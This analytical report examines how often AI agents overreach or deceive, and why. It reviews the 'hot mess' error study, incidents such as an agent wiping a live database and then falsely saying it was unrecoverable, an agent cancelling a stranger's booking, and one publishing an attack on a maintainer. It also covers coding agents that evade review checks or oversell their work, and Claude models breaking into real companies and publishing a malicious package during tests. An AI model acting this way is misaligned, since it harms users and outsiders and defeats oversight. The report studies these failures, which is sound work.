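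The second row shows the limits of the comparison with a guide. Clients who hire an experienced guide for an easy walk are safer than they would be with a novice. The extra danger comes from how people use the greater skill. If they expand a model's work and access more slowly than its error rate falls, they could keep some of the added safety. Competition and convenience encourage faster expansion, since the main reason to pay for a more capable agent is to give it harder work.

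The calculation also doesn't show that risk must rise. If stakes and supervision stayed the same and the amount of work only doubled, harm would fall to a fifth of its former level. Which case applies depends on how people use the model, and tests of its behaviour can't measure that.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

As failures become rarer, their nature may also change. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal in particular. They gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

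error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 10:

| Answers in four runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
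|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 12, 16, 12, 16 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but the first makes the same mistake every time and the second has no consistent lean.

The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software repairs that automatic tests could check, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3. All are now well behind the leading models.

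The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half but more incoherent. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most of the models, but this effect was much smaller than the increase when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a question.

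Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. The remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error), so they apparently learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

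If this pattern holds for working agents, the failures of capable models on long tasks will often look like industrial accidents, with a different thing going wrong each time. Many misfires would fit that description. But whether a failure comes from bias or variance does not determine whether it is a misfire or overreach. An agent that deletes the archive because it always mistakes it for a temporary folder has a consistent bias, but the deletion could be an honest error. Getting around an access restriction is overreach even if the agent does it inconsistently, such as in one run out of 50.

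The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy. When the researchers averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Someone could similarly ask three copies of an agent which folder to delete and stop if they disagree. That would catch many scattered errors but not an error that all three copies share. The answers also have to be compared before anything is deleted, because the deletion can't be undone.

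### Disputes over the "hot mess"

The forum user RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that "incoherence" suggests a confused agent, while the paper measures only what share of a model's errors is random. A nearly perfect model would count as highly incoherent if its few small errors were random. RobertM also thought most of the experiments showed that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones, and saw no basis for conclusions about superintelligent systems.

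In the discussion below the post, one of the paper's authors accepted some of the criticism of the wording and revised the accompanying blog post. The author defended the main findings, saying that greater intelligence did not reliably make errors more consistent and that the link between consistency and task length was very robust. The author also argued that measured trends in simple systems are a better guide to future AI than thought experiments.

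*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding that models' errors are more scattered when their reasoning is longer. Longer reasoning can make more of the wrong answers to a question look plausible, so the link might come from the questions and have little to do with the models.

The measure also misleads when misconduct is rare, because an agent that misbehaves less often scores as more incoherent. Suppose an agent oversteps in a share p of repeated runs of one scenario, and overstepping counts as 1 and behaving properly as 0. The error is then p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p − p², so error-incoherence is 1 − p. An agent that oversteps 39% of the time scores 0.61, and one that oversteps 3.1% of the time scores 0.97.

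An average rate of 3.1% across different scenarios could mean that an agent has a small chance of overstepping in any of them, or that it oversteps every time in about three scenarios out of 100 and never in the others. In the second case error-incoherence is 0, and the agent has a stable tendency with a specific trigger. If its users' work often contained that trigger, the average would greatly understate how often the agent overstepped for them. Testers can distinguish the two cases only by running each scenario many times.

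Finally, the study provides little evidence about agents that learn to cheat. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious mismatch between what the scoring rewarded and what its designers wanted. Where one exists, they worry that more capable agents would stop making other kinds of error but consistently pursue the wrong target, as in reward hacking.

### What changes between two releases

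A new model usually differs from the last one in more than ability. Its developer has also changed the training data, removed loopholes, added training in good conduct and often rewritten the tests. Anthropic credits the improved behaviour of Mythos Preview both to changes in training and to the model's greater "capacity for discernment", but comparing two releases cannot show how much each contributed.

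The two branches of Mythos 5, one trained with extra alignment environments and one without, are more informative because they shared a starting point. Their scores for biased reasoning differ almost as much as those of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, so training choices can produce differences that an observer might easily attribute to ability. Opus 5's improvement during training is ambiguous in the same way, because reinforcement learning can teach skills and good conduct together.

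To isolate the effect of ability, researchers would need to compare models of different sizes that share the same training data and methods, using scenarios that none of the models had helped to shape. The Qwen3 comparison comes close to this for ordinary errors, but did not test whether larger models are more likely to go beyond the access they were given.

Changes to the tests can favour newer models. Once a failure becomes public, developers add it to their tests and train against similar behaviour, so later models should improve on that failure even if others remain. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5.2's real-world behaviour is harder to predict because the model often suspects it is being tested.

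Anthropic's risk ratings depend partly on how much it trusts the tests. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", even though its new model, Mythos 5.1, scored better than Mythos 5. The Mythos 5.1 system card attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the summer's incidents.

Comparisons between releases can still disprove simple rules. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 show that a model can gain hacking skill and overstep less, so greater ability does not always make behaviour worse. Mythos 5 shows that a newer model can be worse than the one before. Extending the trend in biased reasoning up to Mythos Preview would have predicted an average of 2.4 or less for Mythos 5, but it averaged about 4.

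## Accidents and overreach in everyday use

Researchers who write a test decide beforehand what the agent may touch. In everyday use, people often have to work out the limits afterwards, from instructions that nobody wrote with this problem in mind. Three questions help to sort such cases:

1. Did the agent have access to what it changed?
2. Did it have reason to know that the act was unwanted?
3. Would the user have approved if the agent had asked?

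Overreach is sometimes obvious. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected hundreds of cases from posts on X. In one, OpenAI's coding agent Codex was running in read-only mode. It noted this limit in its chain of thought, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. This was overreach even if the user liked the file, because the agent had just acknowledged that it lacked write access.

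In another case, a user told Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear the cache (temporary files), and it deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs and client work. The tool had access to the drive, but it misread the instruction, and the user would certainly have refused if asked to approve the deletion. Most of the drive lay outside the task, so this was also overreach in the wide sense, though by mistake.

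Each question can also be hard to answer. One agent that had to create a demo account used a stored login to write to the live database and give the account a paid subscription. Nobody had supplied the login for that purpose, but if the developer owned the app, he might well have approved. It is especially hard to judge in hindsight whether someone would have approved, because people who have just lost their files will say no, and people who got what they wanted may not think about it.

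### A deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose customers make software by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. But the agent could still run commands on the live database, and it ran one that wiped the records of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

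According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent then told him he could not get the data back. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The false statement may have been a lie or a mistake about how the platform worked, but if Lemkin had believed it, the loss would have been permanent. The agent also wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any mistake, so this one is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

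Nobody seriously disputed that the agent had broken its instructions, but people disagreed about who should have prevented it. Lemkin had relied only on written instructions to protect live data, but Replit's service had given him few other safeguards. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion should never have been possible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the publicity forced Replit to update its agent.

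### One evaluation job, and everyone else's

A researcher asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end only one evaluation, which was no longer producing useful results. The model had all the access it needed and, despite warnings to be careful, stopped everyone's evaluations. The others belonged to other users and were expensive to run.

Anthropic's system card lists the case among the model's "reckless" actions. The company uses the word loosely, for cases where a model appears to ignore common sense or a stated safety constraint, without implying anything about the model's reasoning. One reader objected online that the case seemed out of place because the model had just carelessly shut down the wrong thing, whereas other items on the list involved searching for credentials or hiding unauthorised edits.

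Who is right depends on what the model had seen before it acted. If it had seen a list of the jobs its command would end, with other people's names on it, it went ahead knowingly. If it wrote an overly broad command without checking what it matched, it was careless. Anthropic's short account is compatible with both. Even in the second case, the warnings gave the model a good reason to check, and checking would have taken very little effort.

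### A place on a waiting list

An Australian man, known publicly only as Andrew, asked his AI assistant to book his gym classes. The assistant, an open-source program called OpenClaw running on a Claude model, found a flaw in the gym's booking system that let it reserve places much further ahead than the gym allowed. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account that puts this at several weeks ahead, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports months.

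Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and wanted to be first. The agent found that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the reservation of the stranger at the top of the list. Andrew moved up to third. When he asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, the system returned an error.

The accounts differ on what Andrew asked for. Axios writes that he asked the agent to move him up, but in the version Schneier quotes, he asked only whether that was possible. The agent described the cancellation as a test. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* quotes its apology for using a live call instead of a dry run. The agent could have told Andrew that the only route seemed to be cancelling other people's places, and let him decide. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), concluded that he had not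 explicitly approved the removal.

The early bookings are less clear. When Andrew heard about that loophole, he asked about the waiting list, so he may have been happy with it. But the booking system belonged to the gym, and a customer can't authorise an agent to ignore the gym's rules. Asking whether the user would approve works well when the user owns everything at stake, but badly when the agent's actions affect strangers.

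The damage was small, but it is unclear who was legally responsible for it. A technology lawyer told ABC News that software cannot be liable because it isn't a legal person. The Next Web lists Andrew, OpenClaw's developers, the company behind the model and the gym as parties that could be liable, but there is little settled law on which of them would be.

### A rejected code change

In February 2026 an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a chart-drawing library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner had given it the means to publish, so it did not have to get around any restriction. The post harmed Shambaugh's reputation and put pressure on people who decide what goes into widely used software.

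The main dispute was whether the owner had set the agent up to do this. The owner later published the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found nothing in it explicitly designed to cause such an attack. The prompt is useful evidence, but the owner supplied it and had the most to gain from looking blameless. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave the case 8 out of 9 on their scale for evidence of scheming, the highest score in their collection.

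The three questions sort the four cases as follows:

| Case | Access? | Reason to know the act was unwanted? | Approval if asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Yes | Yes, repeated instructions | No |
| Evaluation jobs | Yes | Warnings to be careful, but perhaps no sign of which jobs the command would end | No |
| Gym waiting list | Only because the system lacked a check | Yes, the place was a stranger's | Probably not |
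| Attack on a maintainer | Yes | No known rule, but an obvious risk to a named person | Unknown |

All four cases are overreach in the wide sense. More ability might have prevented the loss of the evaluation jobs, if the model simply failed to foresee what its command would do. It would have helped much less in the other three cases. The gym assistant found a security flaw that the gym had apparently missed, and the matplotlib agent wrote an attack effective enough to make the agent famous.

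### How often it happens in coding sessions

Famous cases can't show how common such behaviour is, so in 2026 a group of researchers examined 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions, from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from their own use of coding agents. They looked for "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, and "overselling", in which it gives the user a misleadingly good impression of what it has finished or verified. In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling.

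A case was severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to a live system. In one example of monitor evasion, a project required an approving review and a passing automatic check before anyone could add code to its main version. The agent removed both requirements, added its own code, and then restored them. In an example of overselling, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a product, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up the user's decisions and saved them in a file, where other agents would treat them as settled.

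Claude Opus 5 classified the transcripts using a detailed written guide for each behaviour. Another Claude model had drafted the guides, and the researchers revised them by hand after checking results from 100 randomly chosen sessions. They also compared the classifications with a small set they had labelled themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol rechecked the cases marked severe by making the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong, then deciding whether the original judgement should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the guides again.

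This process probably misses some misconduct. The researchers prioritized avoiding false accusations and did not try to measure laziness, which is hard to prove from a transcript. They also told the classifier not to mark honest mistakes as severe. An agent that misread a test result and reported success would not count, so the 2% figures leave out most misfires.

Other choices could make the figures too high. Under the guide, "just get it done" did not authorise an agent to skip a review, yet some users seemed not to mind. One agent repeatedly overrode the protection on a project's main version, and the user just asked it to commit more changes. The user may have approved or may not have noticed.

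The average also doesn't show the large differences between users. Almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion came from one person, possibly because that person's projects had explicit rules about review. Many other sessions had no review process to evade. If only a quarter of sessions had one, for example, a rate of 1.9% across all sessions would mean a rate of 7.6% in sessions where evasion was possible. The higher figure is closer to the p in the accounting formula for expected harm.

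The study can't show whether more capable agents behave better, because people used different models for different work. A model might have a high rate only because its users gave it projects with more rules.

Anthropic reported a far lower rate of concealment. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during the company's internal testing, early versions of Mythos Preview did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. In one such case, the model obtained the exact answer to an estimation problem by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its submitted answer should not be too accurate. In another, it made edits without permission and ensured they would not appear in the change history. Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version.

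The 2% and 0.001% figures differ mostly because they use different definitions. Claiming that untested code works is much more common than covering up a known violation. A long coding session also gives a model more chances to misbehave than a single interaction does. Both figures include only what the monitoring caught, and this limitation matters more for the concealment figure.

### Two scales for serious incidents

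METR has collected 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. It scores the seriousness of each incident separately for overreach, in METR's narrower sense, and for deceptiveness. The deceptiveness score covers what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to the user, erasing records or discouraging anyone from investigating a false claim.

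Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier, judging overreach by how hard the same action would be for a human and deceptiveness by how hard the deception would be to discover reliably.

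Two scales are useful because an agent can do badly on one and well on the other. The gym assistant overreached but was open about it, telling Andrew whose place it had cancelled. An agent that invents test results without touching anything outside its project is dishonest but doesn't overreach. However, the ranking within tiers mixes ability with character. If two agents are equally willing to break out of a sandbox, the one that uses a more difficult method gets the higher overreach score.

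Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record of its actions, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

The collection is not a representative sample. METR took 18 incidents from its own capability tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared two more anonymously. Of the public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from OpenAI, which may just mean that Anthropic publishes more about its models' failures.

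These incidents informed METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" overreached or deceived people. METR based this judgement on selected incidents, its own tests and what the companies disclosed, so "routinely" doesn't tell us the share of ordinary jobs in which this happens.

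METR found no egregious bids for long-term power outside artificial scenarios, and the everyday cases also fit that finding. The gym assistant was trying to get Andrew into a class and the matplotlib agent was trying to get its code accepted. Neither is known to have used its access for anything larger. But METR could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or not reported. It also judged that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

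### Why counts of reports are not rates

The most widely quoted numbers come from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs with funding from AISI. It counts cases that people report on X. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported that cases nearly doubled from June to July 2026. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the counts as 158 in June and 306 in July, with 1,664 recorded in all.

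Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who work at the centre, describe the method in their paper. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. One language model threw out most of the irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest for evidence of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people did not want, or of related behaviour such as disobeying an instruction. These are the numbers from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

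| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 698 |

About three quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. This score means that scheming or something like it is a better explanation than an ordinary mistake, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the report's credibility is in some doubt. The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts, using a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the human consensus, and 0.70 between the two human reviewers. The model was therefore about as reliable as a person at judging a post, though neither could be sure that a screenshot was genuine.

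The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 at the start of the period to 319 at the end, a factor of 4.9. It depends on three things:

reported incidents = sessions × incidents per session × share of incidents that people report

The number of posts about agent misbehaviour depends on how much people use agents, how often the agents misbehave, and how likely people are to post about it, so the count alone doesn't show how often agents misbehave. If people used agents three times as much and became 1.63 times as likely to post about a problem, the count would rise 4.9-fold even if the agents behaved as before.

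Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for changes in attention. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold and the number of negative posts about AI in general grew 1.3-fold, so the increase is less likely to have come only from more people complaining. But neither comparison measures how much more work people were giving to agents, and the researchers accept that greater use or better documentation of incidents could explain some of the rise.

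The July figure also looks less dramatic beside the earlier ones, since it works out at 9.9 incidents a day, compared with 10.0 a day between 9 February and 12 March. If the Observatory was still counting the same way, the number had fallen by June and then returned to about its March level. The OECD's international monitor nevertheless logged the July increase under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

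*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 records that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026, some of which concern earlier events. A plot of the records by entry date would therefore partly measure how quickly the editors worked. Journalists also prefer unusual or harmful events, so a database built from news reports is unlikely to include a case where an agent deletes one programmer's files.

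All these counts depend on somebody noticing what the agent did. The gym assistant told Andrew about the stranger it had removed, and Lemkin could see that his records were gone. If agents became better at hiding such actions, reports could fall while the agents' behaviour got worse.

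## Four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems

Some of the most serious known cases of overreach went unnoticed for weeks or months. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar break-ins. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and that neither had detected the intrusion.

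That search covered 141,006 test runs. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic's staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

### Seven runs with an open connection

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular, an outside partner. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limit on where the model could look for the hidden data. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the filters that block hacking in its released products. The models still had their ordinary safety training.

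The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models in the three cases disclosed in July used only basic hacking techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. They got as far as they did largely through persistence.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it another machine's network address. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going. It tried to quit seven more times. Meanwhile, it found an outsider's machine and mistook it for part of the exercise. It gained full control of the machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model reached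 its text limit.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success, then found a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded the users' records, deleted an account and continued until it lost access. The same company was attacked in three other runs of the task.

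Claude Mythos 5 read in the exercise's documents that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public library of software for the Python programming language. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. This required an account, which required an email address, and the model spent more than 1,000 actions getting past such obstacles. At one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

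The last incident involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's system. Eventually it recognised that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped.

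### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

All four incidents are overreach in the wide sense, but whether the models *knowingly* exceeded their scope depends on what they believed, which Anthropic tried to establish for the three July cases. "Belief" here means what a model treats as true, and a model can treat something as true in its reasoning without acting on it.

Anthropic's researchers read each model's chain of thought and stopped the recorded runs at many points to ask the model questions. They also used resampling, restarting a model from a chosen point in the record, often after editing the evidence it saw, to see whether it acted the same way. They looked for signs of belief in the models' internal activity as well.

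Early in its chain of thought, while trying to register with PyPI, Mythos 5 remarked that the site's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At its next step, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation, because it did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections and took the date, 2026, as proof of staging. The authorities were genuine and the date was correct. When automatic scanners later installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

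To test whether the model could interpret the evidence correctly, the researchers showed fresh copies of the model each output from the incident separately, without the earlier record, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. They did the same with the research model for the period when it was considering whether the internet was real.

| Model | Called real in its own reasoning | Called simulated | Called ambiguous, or no view given | Called real by fresh copies |
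|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1% | 72% | 27% | 79% |
| Research model, while deliberating | 31% | 38% | 31% | 66% |

The fresh copies of Mythos 5 had to answer a question that the model in the incident often ignored, which could explain some of the gap. But even when that model took a position, it called the evidence simulated about 98% of the time.

A more serious objection is that the fresh copies had not read the false statement about internet access. A model that trusts its instructions is right to discount some evidence against them. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance that the internet is real, and each sign of reality is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One sign raises the chance only to 2%, so the model could reasonably keep calling the system simulated. Ten independent signs would raise it to 91%. The actual signs were not independent, because a thorough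 enough simulation would produce all of them. That possibility was worth testing. The research model tested it systematically, but Mythos 5 never did.

Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers to questions acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. Within about 200 actions the figure had fallen to around 15%, and by the time the model published the package it was close to zero. It rose again to between 30% and 40% late in the run, after the software had condensed the earlier record to save space. This pattern suggests that the model's own accumulated activity shaped its view, since the evidence that the internet was real had not weakened.

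Mythos 5 also gave inconsistent answers. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary questioning and 27% when the question included a promise that its operators would not read the reply. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then, when challenged, called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. Even a 5% chance should matter when a model is preparing to attack a public software library and stopping would only leave one exercise unsolved.

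### Changing the evidence

If Mythos 5 attacked *because* it thought everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. To test this, Anthropic restarted it from two points before it had done serious harm, one when it was exploring the network and one when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. Anthropic then added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details, or signs that it was fake.

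At the second point, the added signs of reality raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs whichever kind of evidence it saw. In one run it said that it was looking at either the real PyPI or a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless. At the first point, it acted outside the sandbox in 74% to 89% of runs, again with no significant difference. An experiment of this size could miss a modest effect, but if the model had attacked only because it felt sure it was in a simulation, the signs of reality should have had a large effect.

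The researchers then added a line saying explicitly that the server was live on the public internet and not part of an exercise. After reading it, Mythos 5 never continued with its original plan, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. So the model respected the fact that a target was real, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

These results fit at least two explanations. Mythos 5's reasoning may have been biased, distorting its view of the evidence so that by "might be real" it still meant "almost certainly isn't". Or it may have been reckless, seeing the risk fairly clearly but giving it too little weight. Anthropic found signs of both, though the experiments don't settle how much each contributed. Both are faults of character, because fresh copies of the same model could read most of the evidence correctly.

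A third possibility is that the model knew the internet was real and wrote otherwise. Anthropic's evidence for this is weak. One of its tools translates a model's internal activity into short plain-language descriptions. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of these (19%) the tool produced a description suggesting they were real. But its descriptions can be false. In another test, the tool described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing, which could simply be an accurate summary of what the answers said. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

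### A model that stopped and a model that didn't ask

The research model behaved better than Mythos 5 in several ways. It deliberated at length about whether the internet was real, and some of the evidence it found, such as implausibly fast replies, pointed towards a simulation. When researchers later asked whether it had been biased, it always at least partly agreed, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real. Most importantly, it stopped without prompting when it recognised a real company.

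That last result was probably luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment of recognition and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, the chance that it would stop was 43% within 100 actions and 94% within 500. But if it continued in the other replays because it had settled on a course, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which of these explanations is closer to the truth.

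Recognising the company still made a difference. The model never stopped when a fictitious company's name replaced the real one, but always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. It had difficulty reaching that conclusion from the evidence, and its drive to finish the task seems to have interfered. When its deliberation was replayed with unmistakable evidence that the targets were real, it left them alone every time, but then always looked for simulated ones to attack instead. A model that keeps searching like this will sooner or later be inclined to mistake a real system for a simulated one.

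Opus 4.7 did not make that mistake. Its chain of thought described a real website with real users, and when asked whether the target was a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time. But it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. Asked a more open question, it answered that the most likely explanation was that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise, but gave a 25% chance that the company was unrelated.

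Its grounds were that it could reach the site from the exercise and that the names matched. When the researchers asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not. Yet in replays of the key moments, it considered ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. It could work out that it was overreaching, but seldom did so until somebody asked.

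Notices that Opus 4.7 had no authorisation sharply reduced its attacks, while further evidence that the company was real made no difference to its behaviour.

The early Opus 4.6 was less troubling because it had often tried to give up. In its chain of thought, it never called the internet simulated, but it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others, partly because it discovered this one later.

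### From the July explanation to the September one

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs the model). It argued that the models had been misinformed and so "arguably reasonably" mistook real systems for simulated ones, but it criticised the lengths to which Mythos 5 had gone. It also noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised that its target was real. This was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though Anthropic said that three uncontrolled cases could not establish this.

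By the end of August, the company had identified two faults in the models as well as the operational one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named "motivated reasoning", the company's earlier term for biased reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic still considered the setup partly responsible, because the false statement about the internet gave the models a reason to doubt what they saw, and the shared company name made the limits of Opus 4.7's exercise unclear. It had not yet determined whether the models had knowingly disregarded the evidence.

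The September assessment went further, finding that the behaviour reflected biased reasoning and recklessness. Most of the facts about the incidents were already known in July, and the change came mainly from testing the models' explanations. In July, Anthropic had inferred that the models believed they were in a simulation because they kept saying so. It now regards this as a mistake made in the rush to disclose. The experiments showed that Mythos 5's stated belief had little influence on what it did, and the 5.5% figure made the research model's decision to stop much less encouraging.

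An incident outside the four also counts against the July explanation. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking exercise, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It catalogued 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and AISI had deliberately switched internet access on. An accidentally open connection therefore cannot fully explain how this model behaves.

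The operational explanation was incomplete but not false. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that because the incidents shared a supplier, they are a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate failures by models. This explains well why the incidents clustered in one partner's tests, but it doesn't explain as well why the models behaved so differently once they were on the internet, or why Mythos 5 kept going just after writing that the target might be real.

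The two explanations also lead to different rankings of the incidents. In July, Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 attacks had the most serious impact, since they reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September it was most concerned about Mythos 5, whose package apparently reached only the scanners of security companies. The damage an agent does depends partly on which systems it happens to reach, so the most harmful incident does not necessarily involve the worst behaviour.

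Anthropic also reported that none of the models tried to hide what it had done or worked with other agents, and that none appeared to pursue a goal beyond the exercise. The company had seen milder forms of both faults before, and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

### How far the findings can be trusted

Seven runs by four models trained months apart are not enough to estimate how often any of the models would behave this way. Dividing the six runs found in July by the 141,006 that Anthropic searched does not give a useful rate either. Anthropic had selected runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and it has not said how many were runs where the connection was actually open and the model could get no further with its intended task.

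The experiments produced many more observations, but nearly all of them start from the same three records. They show how a model behaves in one situation and small variations on it. Edited records may also look odd to a model, and when a replay ran for several steps, another Claude model simulated the result of each command. Another problem is that in replays that start late in a run, the model is continuing harmful behaviour already on the record. This matters less for the main experiment on Mythos 5, which began before the harmful acts.

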